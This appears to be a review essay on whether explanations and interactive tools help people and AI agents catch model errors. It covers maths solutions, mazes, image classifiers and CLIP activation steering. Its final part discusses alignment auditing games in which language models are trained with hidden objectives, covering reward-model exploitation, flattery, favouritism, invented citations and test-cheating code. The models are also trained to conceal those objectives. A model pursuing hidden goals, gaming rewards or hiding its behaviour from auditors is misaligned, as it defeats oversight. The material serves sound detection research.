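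If nine in ten answers had been wrong, as in the experiment by Zhou and colleagues, the students with highlights would have judged about 58% correctly and those without about 73%. The second figure is almost exactly what that experiment's plain-text group scored. But Li and colleagues cite a 2023 result in which OpenAI's GPT-4 solved 97% of the GSM8K problems. If 97% of the answers were right, the students with highlights would score about 84% and those without about 79%. The highlights would look like an improvement, even though they led students to miss more of the errors.

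### The cost of checking

Effort may explain why the layout matters to students who can do school mathematics. People who get advice from an AI can accept it, which takes no effort but will sometimes be a mistake, or they can engage with the task by solving it themselves or checking the advice. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) propose that people weigh the effort of each option against how much they value a right answer. On this account, an explanation reduces overreliance only if it makes checking much easier. If reading the explanation takes as much work as solving the problem, people will often skip it.

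Five experiments with a total of 731 participants tested this using mazes. Each maze had four possible exits, and a simulated AI suggested the right one 80% of the time. Some participants also saw the AI's route highlighted on the maze. When the suggestion was wrong, the route passed through a wall, so anyone who traced it could see the mistake.

In the first experiment, the researchers varied the size of the maze. The highlighted route made no detectable difference to overreliance on a 10 by 10 grid, which people can solve quickly without help. The researchers had predicted a reduction on a 25 by 25 grid but did not find a clear one. On a 50 by 50 grid, the route reduced overreliance substantially. The published estimate of 1.74 (95% interval 0.89 to 2.76) appears to be a difference in log-odds. If so, the route cut the odds of accepting a wrong suggestion to about a sixth. Someone who would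 have accepted half of the wrong suggestions without it would accept about 15% with it.

The second experiment is the most relevant to the mathematics result because it changed the form of the explanation but kept the content nearly the same. New participants got the route as a list of directions ("left, up, right") beside the maze, and had to trace each direction on the grid to check it. Their odds of accepting a wrong suggestion were about five times as high as with the highlighted route, on both the medium and the large mazes. The written directions did not reduce overreliance compared with giving no explanation.

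In a third, exploratory experiment, the route turned blue after it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong suggestion. The fourth experiment varied the reward instead of the effort, and people relied on wrong suggestions less when they earned 50 cents for solving a maze correctly than when they earned one cent.

The last experiment measured how much people valued the explanations. They chose repeatedly between a maze with only the AI's suggestion, which paid 100 credits, and a maze that also had an explanation, which paid less. The lower payment changed with each choice until it settled. People gave up about 19 more credits for highlighted routes than for written ones, and about 17 more for highlights on a medium maze than on an easy one. The experiment therefore measured the value of an explanation separately from overreliance. Without such a measure,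 someone defending the account could explain away almost any failure by saying that the task was not hard enough, which is how Vasconcelos and colleagues explain the medium mazes in the first experiment.

The mazes were also unusually favourable to explanations. A route through a wall proves that the suggestion is wrong, and the researchers made sure that every wrong suggestion came with one. A list of feature-importance scores contains no such proof, because it can describe a bad loan decision accurately without showing that the decision is bad. Before turning to mazes, Vasconcelos and colleagues had preregistered two similar studies with questions about Wikipedia passages. They stopped both early because the effects did not look large, and they do not report the results. They suspect that the passages in the hard version were still easy to skim, even with five paragraphs instead of one.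 That may be right, but the evidence for their account comes from the mazes, where the results fitted it.

### Does the account fit the mathematics result?

As with a maze route, a reader can check each step of written working against the problem and the steps before it. The graph and the highlighted route both put the things a person has to compare next to each other, and in both experiments people caught more mistakes when they didn't have to search.

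The account may also explain why the formats made a bigger difference to naming the wrong step than to judging the solution. The graph raised accuracy by 19 percentage points for naming the step and by 12 for judging the solution. A student can judge Tony's solution without reading it, by working out the answer herself (56 minutes) and seeing that the model got 63. To name the wrong step, she has to go through the model's working, which the graph makes easier.

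But Zhou and colleagues did not measure the effort of checking, and their times don't show whether the graph reduced it. Students may have been a little faster with the graph, but the students in the highlighting experiment were clearly faster and caught fewer errors. A highlight shows where a number came from but not whether the next step follows, so it makes an answer quicker to read without necessarily making it easier to check.

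The mathematics experiment also measured fault detection rather than reliance. The students' only job was to look for errors, whereas the people in the mazes wanted to find the exit and could decide how much checking was worthwhile. A student with homework to finish is in a similar position to the people in the mazes. She may never open the graph if the answer looks plausible, and Zhou and colleagues' results don't show how often she would open it.

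## Image classifiers: guiding attention and switching internal features

An image classifier gives a label without any working that a person could check line by line, as a student can with a mathematics solution. The explanation is usually a heat map or a few similar pictures. To learn why the classifier called a bird a tanager, a person has to test it in some other way. Researchers have tried letting people choose which parts of a picture the classifier uses, and letting them switch off features inside the model.

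### Choosing where a bird classifier looks

Nguyen, Taesiri and colleagues (2024), in *Allowing humans to interactively guide machines where to look does not always…*, built an interface for a classifier that identifies bird species. The classifier works in three steps:

1. It finds the 50 training images that are most similar to the new image.
2. It divides the new image into a grid of 7 by 7 patches and compares these with the patches of each of the 50 images.
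3. It predicts a species from how well the patches match.

The static explanation showed five training images of the predicted species and marked the patches that matched best. In the interactive version, people could also select patches, and the classifier repeated the comparison using only those. In one example, the classifier used patches from a cardinal's body and labeled the bird a summer tanager. When the user included the beak, the label changed to cardinal.

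The 18 participants were machine-learning experts, most of them master's or doctoral students. They made 1,400 decisions to accept or reject the classifier's original label, which was wrong for half of the images. With the interactive version, they tried about two selections per image.

| Correct decisions | Static | Interactive |
|---|---|---|
| Label was right (accept) | 85.2% | 86.8% |
| Label was wrong (reject) | 60.1% | 59.4% |
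| All images | 72.7% | 73.6% |

Interactivity made no significant difference, and people accepted about four in ten wrong labels with or without it. A rough calculation from the published spreads suggests that its effect on how often people rejected wrong labels was between a 9-percentage-point decrease and an 8-point increase. The actual uncertainty is larger, because the calculation treats each batch of 20 decisions as independent, but some people completed several batches.

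Guidance sometimes replaced one wrong label with another. In one example, the classifier labeled a chipping sparrow a Baird's sparrow. As a user selected different patches, the label changed to clay-colored, then vesper, then savannah sparrow, but never to the right species. Nguyen and colleagues point out that the right species may be missing from the 50 training images found in the first step. If so, no selection of patches can produce the right label, because the user controls only the comparison that follows. She may conclude that the classifier is unsure about this bird, but she can't see that the search for similar images went wrong.

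The researchers also broke down the decisions by what happened to the label when people selected patches:

| Original label | After the user's selections | Users who rejected the original label |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Stayed the same | 9% |
| Right | Changed to a wrong one | 25% |
| Wrong | Stayed the same | 47% accepted, 53% rejected |
| Wrong | Changed to other wrong ones | 62% |
| Wrong | Changed to the right one | 65% |

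People were more suspicious of a label that changed, whether or not it had been right. This suspicion is useful only if wrong labels change more often than right ones, and the paper does not report how often each changed. When a wrong label changed to the correct species, it helped people little more than when it changed to another wrong one.

Nguyen and colleagues suspect that control made so little difference because the birds were well centred and easy to see, so the classifier usually attended to the right parts without guidance. Guidance might be more useful for cluttered scenes, but they did not test any.

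### Changing the display or changing the picture

Other controls help people read an explanation without changing what the classifier looks at. Panigrahi, Jinturkar and colleagues (2025), in *Interactivity x Explainability*, compared several of them with 24 people who had varying experience of machine learning and birdwatching. Participants saw mock-up explanations for a bird classifier: heat maps, scores for features such as wings, and important regions taken from training images. Each type came in a static version and three interactive ones:

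- **Filtering:** a slider hides the less important parts of the explanation.
- **Overlays:** hovering over the explanation names a part of the bird or shows where it is.
- **Editing:** six menus each change one part of the bird, for example from a red wing to a blue one, and the prediction and explanation update.

Participants had about two minutes with each explanation and then named the most and least important parts of the bird. Eighteen people liked the overlays, which they also rated as the easiest way to match regions of the picture to parts of the bird. Twelve said filtering made the explanations less overwhelming.

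Twelve people found editing overwhelming. Six menus with two options each gave 2⁶ = 64 possible birds, and 11 people struggled to separate the effects of different edits. In 61 of 72 trials, people coped by changing one part and restoring it before trying the next. This method shows how each part affects the prediction on its own, but it covers only 7 of the 64 birds. People using it would not discover that a classifier changes its prediction only when the wing and the head are both blue.

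Yet editing cleared up some misunderstandings. The static chart of feature scores confused sixteen people, and six of them worked out how to read it by editing the bird and watching the bars move. Twenty found editing useful for understanding the model's reasoning in general. These are their own impressions, and ratings of how well they understood the model did not differ significantly between versions. The study also did not include a defect for them to find.

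Editing has an advantage for finding defects because each edit produces a new prediction, which may contradict the explanation. The more popular controls, filtering and overlays, do not run the classifier again, so if a heat map marks the wrong region, the slider only shows more or less of the same mistake. However, Panigrahi and colleagues warn that people might keep editing until the explanation seems to agree with what they already believed.

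### How activation steering works

Real photographs are harder to edit than a bird that people can change through six menus. In *From Attribution to Action*, Labarta, Dreyer and colleagues (2026) instead let people change what happens inside the model, a technique called activation steering. Their web tool, SemanticLens, works with CLIP, a widely used model that turns images and text into lists of numbers. To classify an image, CLIP picks the label whose numbers are most similar to the image's.

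A single number in such a list rarely stands for one recognisable thing. The researchers therefore train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the list as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025) developed the method behind the tool in *From What to How*. Their dictionary has 30,000 features, of which at most 64 are active for any image. Researchers also use sparse autoencoders to examine language models.

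To name a feature, the software collects the images that activate it most strongly and finds the text label that fits them best. It then ranks the features by their attribution, which estimates how much each one contributes to the score of a label:

attribution = activation × change in the label's score per unit of activation

For each feature, the user can set a slider *m* anywhere from −1 to +1:

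new activation = old activation × (1 + *m*)

At −1 the feature is off, at 0 it is unchanged, and at +1 it is twice as strong. In a simplified, invented example, CLIP classifies a photograph of a banana with the word "zebra" written on it. A lettering feature has an activation of 4, and each unit of activation adds 3 points to the "zebra" score. A fruit feature has an activation of 3 and adds 3 points per unit to the "banana" score.

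| Setting | Score for "zebra" | Score for "banana" | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both features unchanged | 12 | 9 | Zebra |
| Lettering off (*m* = −1) | 0 | 9 | Banana |
| Fruit doubled (*m* = +1) | 12 | 18 | Banana |

Both changes correct the prediction, but only switching off the lettering feature shows that the lettering caused the error. Doubling the fruit feature makes it outweigh the lettering feature, which still adds 12 points to the wrong label.

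In the real model the features interact, so attribution is only an estimate, and many features have little effect when changed alone. Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, found that only 10–15% of features in CLIP's deeper layers could steer its output precisely. Some of the remaining features did almost nothing even at full strength, and some affected hundreds of concepts at once. Joseph and colleagues suggest that some features may work only in combination. So if a slider has no effect, the user can't conclude that the model doesn't use what the feature represents.

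### Eight practitioners and two defects

Labarta and colleagues interviewed eight machine-learning researchers and engineers while they used the tool. Seven had never tried steering before. Each session took about 40 minutes and had two tasks, with two images per task. The tool showed the true label next to CLIP's prediction, so people could see which predictions were wrong.

In the first task, CLIP classified images by the text in them instead of the objects. In the second, its job predictions were gender-biased, shifting towards lower-status professions when a woman replaced a man in the picture.

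| | Writing in the image | Gender bias |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised the defect | 7 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Identified the feature responsible | 6 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| Corrected the prediction | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Average number of attempts | 2.1 | 1.5 |

Participants could correct a prediction without finding the defect. One never recognised that writing was the problem but fixed the prediction on the fourth attempt. Another strengthened the features for bananas and cities until CLIP gave the right answers, without identifying the feature that had caused the errors. The other seven suppressed features, which tests whether a suspected feature caused the error. The interface may have encouraged this, since it ranked features by how much they contributed to the wrong prediction.

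Participants may not have needed steering to recognise the defects either. In each task, they first explored the explanations without the sliders until they began to form hypotheses or stopped making progress. One person guessed at this stage that CLIP had read the text. The published counts do not show how many people recognised each defect before they could steer.

People's stated reasons for trust changed after steering. Before it, two people expressed strong trust in the explanations because they seemed plausible and coherent. Afterwards, six of the eight based their trust on how the model responded to their changes. One participant first said the explanation was "very consistent with what I saw" and later called steering "a kind of verification of my hypothesis". Three people set conditions for their trust, such as results on a full test set.

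These are better reasons for trust, but the researchers did not measure whether anyone's trust matched the model's reliability. They also cannot attribute the change to steering, because everyone saw the static phase first. By the time the sliders appeared, people had had more practice with the interface and more time with the same images. The tasks also came in a fixed order, which may explain why the second took fewer attempts, as Labarta and colleagues acknowledge. A comparison group that kept the static explanations for the same length of time would have helped separate the effect of steering from that of practice.

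Participants at first had no way to test the model's response, so they could hardly have cited such a test as a reason for trust. Some of the change may therefore reflect what they had just been doing rather than a lasting difference in how they judge explanations.

Only one participant understood that the slider rescaled a feature's activation. Most of the others thought it changed the model's weights, and one compared it to fine-tuning, which means training the model further. Someone who believes this may think she has repaired the model when she has only changed its prediction for one image. But three participants pointed out that correcting single predictions doesn't guarantee a fix for other images, and three worried that changing one feature might affect others.

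### Cues that nobody suspects

The defects in both steering tasks were easy to see in the images, and one participant asked for a case where they "genuinely could not figure it out on their own". In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) had already studied the harder problem of a misleading cue that the user has no reason to suspect.

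One of the researchers' models estimated a child's stage of development from an X-ray of the hand. They added a hospital tag to the training X-rays of children who had not reached puberty, so the model learned to use the tag instead of the bones. They trained other models to rely on a striped pattern or a blurred background. They counted a model as defective if adding the cue to other images made it predict the associated class more than 85% of the time. For sound models, the figure was below 10%.

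Heat maps marked the tag when it was in the X-ray but seldom marked the blur. They also tended to mark the tag even when the model did not rely on it, which could lead an engineer to report a defect that did not exist.

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the heat maps gave no reliable warning on X-rays without a tag. Their measurements are a little less clear, because for three of the four heat-map methods, the maps from defective and sound models were only weakly similar. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) also disputes the general conclusion, proposing another way to score explanations and arguing that some may reveal unknown cues. But an engineer with one model has no sound copy to compare it with, and she could not tell from an odd-looking map that she should check for hospital tags.

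The researchers then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. The scale ran from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Some people received a warning about possible misleading cues.

| Median rating | Sound model, no warning | Defective model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Defective model, warning |
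|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Heat map | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, explanations lowered the rating of the defective model from 4 to 3, a sign of some doubt but not a rejection. With a warning, only people who saw concept scores rejected it. These scores measure how strongly a prediction depends on a concept the user chooses, such as a tag. The user has to think of the concept first and collect example images.

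### Does steering remove the need for suspicion?

The autoencoder builds its dictionary of features without the user's help, so a feature for lettering can appear at the top of the list before she has thought of it. Seven of the eight practitioners looked through the features for suspicious ones, and four of those seven also started with the highest-ranked features.

But the image has to contain the cue. If an X-ray has no tag, a feature that responds only to tags has an activation of 0 and therefore an attribution of 0, so the ranking gives the engineer no reason to look at it. Moving the slider has no effect either, because 0 × (1 + *m*) is 0 at every setting. She could set the feature to a fixed strength instead, as Joseph and colleagues did, but she would have to pick it out of thousands of features.

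The engineer also has to recognise that the cue is misleading. Most people would object if a "woman" feature made CLIP less likely to call someone a doctor, but it is harder to judge whether a classifier should rely on colour in a photograph of a skin lesion. Dreyer and colleagues found that a classifier built on a medical version of CLIP used a red background as evidence that a lesion was not melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. When they manipulated the red in the images, the classifier's accuracy on melanomas fell from 80.5% to 59.9%. They found the cue by ranking features for a whole class of images, so the engineer is less likely to miss a cue because she chose the wrong picture.

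Software can also suggest which features to inspect. Dreyer and colleagues flag a feature when it matters far more for an image than it usually does for the predicted class. Their search led to more than 220 failure cases in CLIP, including confusion between crane birds and crane machines, but they still had to inspect the flagged features themselves.

*Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues, 2026) starts from a classifier's mistakes. The method calculates a small internal change that would help correct each mistake, then looks for concepts that these changes repeatedly add or remove. If a classifier mistakes a waterbird for a landbird because the bird is standing in a wood, the correction should remove the concept for a land background. The method found the misleading backgrounds in a set of bird pictures. In photographs of faces, where the known misleading cue was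 gender, the concepts it found matched gender only partly.

Other methods need even less from the user. *SPELUNKA* (2026) looks for unexpected associations without class labels. In one test, it found a link between smiling and the phrase "good person". In *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025), an AI agent proposes hypotheses about a classifier's biases and runs experiments to test them.

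Such tools mean the user doesn't have to think of every cue herself, but someone still has to decide which associations are defects. This takes expertise, as the melanoma classifier shows. After the researchers retrained it to rely less on red backgrounds, one of the red features began to count as evidence for melanoma. Dreyer and colleagues note that this is medically valid if the feature responds to the lesion itself, but not if it responds to the background.

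### When the explanation is wrong

A user who probes a model usually takes her first hypothesis from an explanation, which may be wrong. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how much incorrect explanations affect understanding. The study used artificial curves instead of photographs so that its 200 participants could not rely on knowing what a bird looks like.

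Each curve wandered at random over 200 points, with a peak or valley added to one stretch of 30 points. A simulated AI assigned curves with a peak to class A and those with a valley to class B. A heat map showed people where to look but not which shape was there. For three of the four groups, the researchers shifted the marked region so that it covered only part of the right stretch. At 70% correctness, for example, it covered 21 of the 30 points and included an irrelevant part of the curve.

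People practised on 20 curves with feedback, then predicted the AI's decision for 20 more without it. Guessing would be right half the time.

| Correctness of the heat map | Correct predictions | Named the right pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Predictions were significantly worse at 70% and 55% than with a fully correct map. The result for 85% was inconclusive because the true effect could be anything from a loss of 15 percentage points to a gain of 2. In the 70% and 55% groups, nobody got more than three quarters of the predictions right, but around four in ten people agreed that they understood how the AI worked.

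Even with a correct map, many people predicted the model's decisions with close to chance accuracy. Of the 23 who predicted at least 80% of the decisions correctly, only 12 could name the pattern.

Every group saw a heat map, so Baer and colleagues can't tell whether the poor maps misled people or just failed to help them. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes image experiments in which people with uninformative explanations became worse at predicting a classifier's decisions, which suggests that the explanations did harm.

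Participants in the curve experiment could not probe the AI. If they could have flattened the marked region, they would probably have noticed when a map was completely wrong, because the AI's decision would have stayed the same. A map that was 70% correct might have passed this test. Flattening 21 of the 30 points would remove most of the peak and could well change the decision, which would make the whole marked region look important.

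Steering can confirm a wrong explanation in a similar way. If a practitioner switches off the feature that SemanticLens calls "woman" and the predicted job changes, she learns that the feature affects the prediction, but not whether its name is right. A feature that responded to long hair could produce the same result. The names come from another version of CLIP, which Dreyer and colleagues warn may have misleading associations. Four of the eight practitioners found these written descriptions confusing, while seven valued the example images, which let them check what a feature responds to.

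## Language models with planted behaviours: audits with different tools

The steering experiment with the image classifier had no group without the sliders, so it could not measure how much they helped. In an auditing game, the organisers train a behaviour into a language model and ask investigators who don't know what it is to find it. Because the organisers know the answer, they can measure fault detection directly and judge a tool by how much more often investigators succeed with it than without it.

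### Human teams and a hidden objective

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) proposed such games in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. Their model's hidden objective was to get high scores from reward models, the programs that rate a language model's answers during training. Reward models make mistakes, and a model with this objective exploits those mistakes even when users would prefer a different answer. It might, for example, recommend bottled water far too often. The researchers also trained the model to keep its objective secret.

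*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four human teams, who had several techniques available, found the objective. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) attributes these successes to inspecting the model's active features with a sparse autoencoder, the same kind of network that supplied the sliders for the image classifier.

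Three successes in four attempts show that people can uncover a behaviour that a language model conceals, but they fit a true success rate anywhere from about 20% to nearly 100%. With so few teams, it is also hard to separate the value of a tool from the skill of the people using it. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) reports a less successful game, in which a team of three or four people misclassified most of the models.

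Human games are also hard to repeat, because nobody can play again after learning the answer and there are few expert auditors to recruit. Anthropic's *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents*, published in 2025, replaced the teams with an AI agent, a language model that works through a task on its own and chooses which tool to use next. The agent solved the game of Marks and colleagues 13% of the time. It tended to fixate on its early hypotheses, but when Anthropic ran many agents in parallel and combined their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. Tools for examining the model's internals and for searching its training data were key to winning. Anthropic had used this game to develop the agent, so the success rates may be inflated.

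### AuditBench: 56 models and one investigator

An agent can restart the same game from scratch any number of times, so researchers can compare many tools. Sheshadri and colleagues compared tools on 56 versions of the language model Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 planted behaviours. One version flatters every user, another invents citations about AI safety, and a third praises the work of Anthropic's researchers but treats everyone else normally.

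The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways. They trained some models on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. They trained others on 40,000 invented documents that described a model with the behaviour. They then trained every model not to confess, using one of two methods. In the basic method, the model learned to imitate answers that did not reveal the behaviour. In the stronger method, KTO, it also learned from confessions marked as bad examples. Fourteen behaviours, two ways of planting them and two kinds of concealment training make 56 models.

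The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could always chat with the model under investigation, and in most conditions it also had one extra tool. At the end of each run it named ten candidate behaviours, and it succeeded if any matched the planted one. It investigated each model 16 times with each tool, for a total of 896 runs per tool.

| Extra tool | What it does | Behaviour found |
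|---|---|---|
| Varied text completion | A second AI writes up to 100 openings of a text, and the model continues them | 58.0% |
| Varied user messages | The model writes the user's side of many different conversations | 53.2% |
| Varied first words | The model continues many answers whose opening words are fixed | 51.6% |
| None | The agent only chats with the model | 35.5% |
| The top three tools without the second AI | The agent has to write each prompt itself | 34.5–35.0% |
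| Ready-made test reports | Another agent supplies summaries of its 50 most suspicious conversations | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | Shifts the model's internal activity towards honesty and shows the answers with and without the shift | 22.3% |

Honesty steering was one of five tools that worked on the model's internals. Another steered the model towards confessing, and the other three described its internal activity, one as a list of features, one as likely next words and one in sentences. A calculation from the published differences suggests that the five tools averaged about 35%, the same as chat alone, and that without honesty steering the average was 38% or 39%.

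### Why varied prompts helped

Prompting improved results when a second AI wrote many different prompts at once. When the agent had to write the prompts itself, the three prompting tools were no better than chat and, by the calculation above, did slightly worse than most of the internals tools. The table therefore doesn't show that talking to a model generally works better than looking inside it.

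Many planted behaviours appear only in particular circumstances. Suppose 3% of prompts trigger one. An investigator who tries five unrelated prompts has a 14% chance of seeing it at least once (1 − 0.97⁵). With 100 prompts, the chance is 95%.

The agent seldom explored this widely without the second AI. In two thirds of the runs that offered text completion but not the second AI, the agent never used text completion. When it could choose the first words of the model's answer, it often chose words that the model would probably have produced anyway. The second AI solved this problem by supplying the tests.

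Varied prompts can reveal a trigger that nobody suspects. One model favoured Anthropic's researchers, but the agent rarely discovered this by chatting with it, because the agent had no reason to claim to work there. When the model wrote the user's messages instead, it produced users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the model treated people from different AI companies. With this tool, the agent found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another, while none of the internals tools helped.

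Internals tools did help with a model that was sceptical of AI regulation. Chat alone exposed the scepticism in one run out of 16. A list of active features raised that to eight, because it included features for AI governance and regulation, and the agent then asked about AI policy. Sentences describing the model's internal activity raised it to 14. Varied text completion and varied first words each exposed it in 15.

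A relevant clue did not always lead the agent to the defect. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that passed only the given tests. The feature list pointed to the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code and did not work out what the model did wrong.

Some tools did harm by drawing the agent away from its own tests. Models under honesty steering often reported faults they did not have, and the agent investigated these. Agents that read the ready-made reports probed the model only about a third as often as agents without them, and half of the agents with reports used their probes to check ideas from the reports. A ready-made summary may discourage probing, as the charts may have done for the practitioners who studied the census models.

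Results also depend on how well a tool is built. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) presents a redesigned version of honesty steering. An agent using it found 83–91% of the behaviours in the models trained on documents, compared with 35–39% using the original tool and 42–44% without steering. AuditBench's ranking therefore compares particular tools and does not show whether prompts or internals are the better source of evidence.

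### The way the behaviour was planted

Success also depended on how a model had been trained. Averaged over all tools, the agent found 51.3% of behaviours in the models that learned them from documents and had basic concealment training, compared with 22.2% in those that learned them from conversations and had stronger concealment training.

| How the model learned the behaviour | Concealment training | Effect of the internals tools compared with chat alone |
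|---|---|---|
| Documents | Basic | +6.7 percentage points |
| Conversations | Basic | Less than 1 point either way |
| Documents | Stronger | −3.5 points |
| Conversations | Stronger | −3.8 points |

Even the best tool, varied text completion, led because of its results on the models trained on documents. It found 86.6% of their behaviours after basic concealment training and 82.6% after the stronger kind. Its overall average was 58.0%, so it can have found only about 31% in the models trained on conversations. A model trained on thousands of documents about its own behaviour may reproduce parts of them when it continues a text, which would explain the difference. A real model with a harmful habit would not normally have been trained on descriptions of that habit.

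Szablewski and colleagues isolated the effect of training more carefully. They planted three harmless behaviours in small models, one of which was mentioning submarines whenever a conversation turned to the military. They used seven training methods and adjusted each so that models with the same behaviour showed it about equally often. Some versions were still much easier to diagnose than others. With one internals tool, an AI investigator identified the behaviour 41.1% of the time on average in models trained directly, but only 16.3% of the time in models that learned it by imitating another model's answers.

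The best results generally came from comparing a model with a copy from before the behaviour was planted. The tools did worse without such a copy, and an auditor of a real model often doesn't have one.

Whether a tool helps can also depend on the behaviour. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, planted three biases in a model that answers medical questions: diagnosing rheumatoid arthritis in women, recommending aggressive treatment for young patients and choosing low doses for Asian patients. Three tools that use the model's internals helped an agent find the racial bias, but honesty steering made the agent worse at finding the age bias. Without any of these tools, the agent did best on models whose written reasoning mentioned the bias.

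Planting a behaviour can also damage a model. Wang and colleagues tested a model that other researchers had trained to decide whether to buy a car. When asked to explain its decision, the model gave no reasons, because it had learned to answer only yes or no. Tests on such a model can make conversation look less useful for auditing than it would be with an ordinary chatbot.

### Models with nothing to find

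Every model in AuditBench had a planted behaviour, and the agent always named ten candidates, so the benchmark does not measure a false-alarm rate. A company that received ten possible faults from an auditor, at most one of them planted, would have a lot to check.

*Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) tested this problem by having an AI auditor read a model's answers to 50 questions that invited the model to confess. When the model had no planted behaviour, the auditor correctly found nothing in 49% of attempts with one set of instructions to the model and 53% with another. At these rates, if a company checked 20 models and one had a hidden behaviour, the auditor would wrongly accuse nine or ten of the other 19.

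The organisers of a game may not know every defect either. Sheshadri and colleagues scanned 11,060 records of their agent's investigations for behaviours they had not planted, and found that some models wrote the user's reply after finishing their own answer. An agent that reported this genuine defect during the game would have received no credit. The cause was a mistake in the data for the stronger concealment training, where about 11% of the examples had a user's message in place of the model's answer. They corrected the data, retrained the affected models and repeated their experiments.

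### Would this change the answer?

In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) studied behaviours that nobody had planted. In one example, a user asked the language model Gemma-3-27B to explain code containing the function randomNum(max, min), which picks a random whole number from 0 to max − 1 and adds min. With the values 10 and 2, the function returns numbers from 2 to 11, but in 26 of 30 attempts Gemma's explanations put the top of the range at or near 10.

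The parameter names may have caused the model's error. If so, renaming them should prevent it, even though the code would work the same way. When an AI investigator changed "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in only one of 30 answers.

The researchers automated this kind of probing in four steps:

1. A language model answers thousands of prompts, most of them from real conversations, 30 times each.
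2. An AI investigator picks out unexpected behaviours.
3. For each behaviour, the investigator makes 10 to 15 edits to the prompt, collects 30 new answers after each edit and measures how often the behaviour still occurs.
4. An AI judge checks whether these experiments support the investigator's explanation.

This cost about $2 per behaviour, excluding the cost of running the model under study. The researchers also used the results as an answer key for testing other tools. They turned the edits into claims, such as "renaming the parameters would change how often this error occurs by at least 30 percentage points". They counted a claim as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and as false if it was at most 15.

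A separate AI agent then judged how likely each claim was to be true. It saw the original conversation, and in some conditions it could also use a tool that described the model's internal activity. The score is the chance that the agent rates a random true claim above a random false one, so guessing would score 0.5.

| Agent making the prediction | Conversation only | With answers to questions about internals | With written descriptions of internals | With lists of features |
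|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

None of the tools helped any of the agents, and two of the tools made Gemini perform clearly worse. The test used 1,294 claims about Gemma, and the result was the same for a second model. Karvonen and colleagues had another AI spend a night trying to improve the instructions and settings for each tool, without success.

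The tools usually detected both what the edit would change and the behaviour, but not the connection between them. The written descriptions stated that one caused the other for only three of 479 true claims. With these descriptions, Opus more often concluded that an edit would make no difference. Its accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on edits that made a difference and rose from 74% to 81% on edits that did not.

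The experiment tested whether an agent can predict the effect of a prompt edit from the model's internals. It did not let the agent edit the prompt or steer the model, because either would let the agent look up the answer. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who can use the model could run the edit and would not need the tool. They see the test as practice for harder questions where no clean edit exists, such as whether a model behaved well because it recognised that it was being tested.

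### Asking the model about itself

A user might also ask the model directly whether an edit would change its answer. Karvonen and colleagues tried this with online posts whose writers wanted to know if they had behaved badly. The user gave an opinion, the model gave its verdict, and the researchers then asked the model whether its verdict would have been the same without the user's opinion. Removing the opinion actually changed the verdict in half of the 300 cases.

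Qwen3-8B, a small model, always predicted that its verdict would change, while the much larger Qwen3.5-397B never did. Both were right half the time, and their replies gave the user no information about the case at hand. A follow-up question can therefore produce a confident but uninformative explanation.

After training on the results of thousands of other edits, the small model correctly predicted 82% of the cases in which its verdict would change and wrongly predicted a change in 9% of the others. This does not seem to be self-knowledge, because in a separate test on more varied behaviours, another model trained on the same data about Qwen3-8B predicted Qwen3-8B's behaviour as well as Qwen3-8B did.

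### From planted to natural behaviours

Karvonen and colleagues doubt that success with planted behaviours carries over to natural ones. Narrow training often leaves something conspicuous inside a model. For example, if researchers train a model to keep a word secret, an investigator can look for an active concept that the prompt doesn't mention. But Gemma's prompt contained the names "max" and "min", so finding them inside the model was unremarkable. The tools did not show that these names caused the error, which is what the investigator needed to know.

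This is a plausible explanation, but the two kinds of test differ in more than the origin of the behaviour. In an auditing game, the investigator has to discover an unknown behaviour, whereas the agent in the test by Karvonen and colleagues already knew the behaviour and had to judge a proposed cause. A tool might be good at suggesting where to look but poor at confirming a cause, whether or not anyone planted the behaviour. The contrast with earlier games is also smaller than it appears, because lists of features brought little overall benefit in AuditBench either.

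### What an agent's success says about people

AuditBench gives good evidence that trying many different prompts helps an AI agent find planted behaviours. People might gain less from the same tool, because a batch of 100 answers can contain nearly 10,000 words, which would take about 40 minutes to read.

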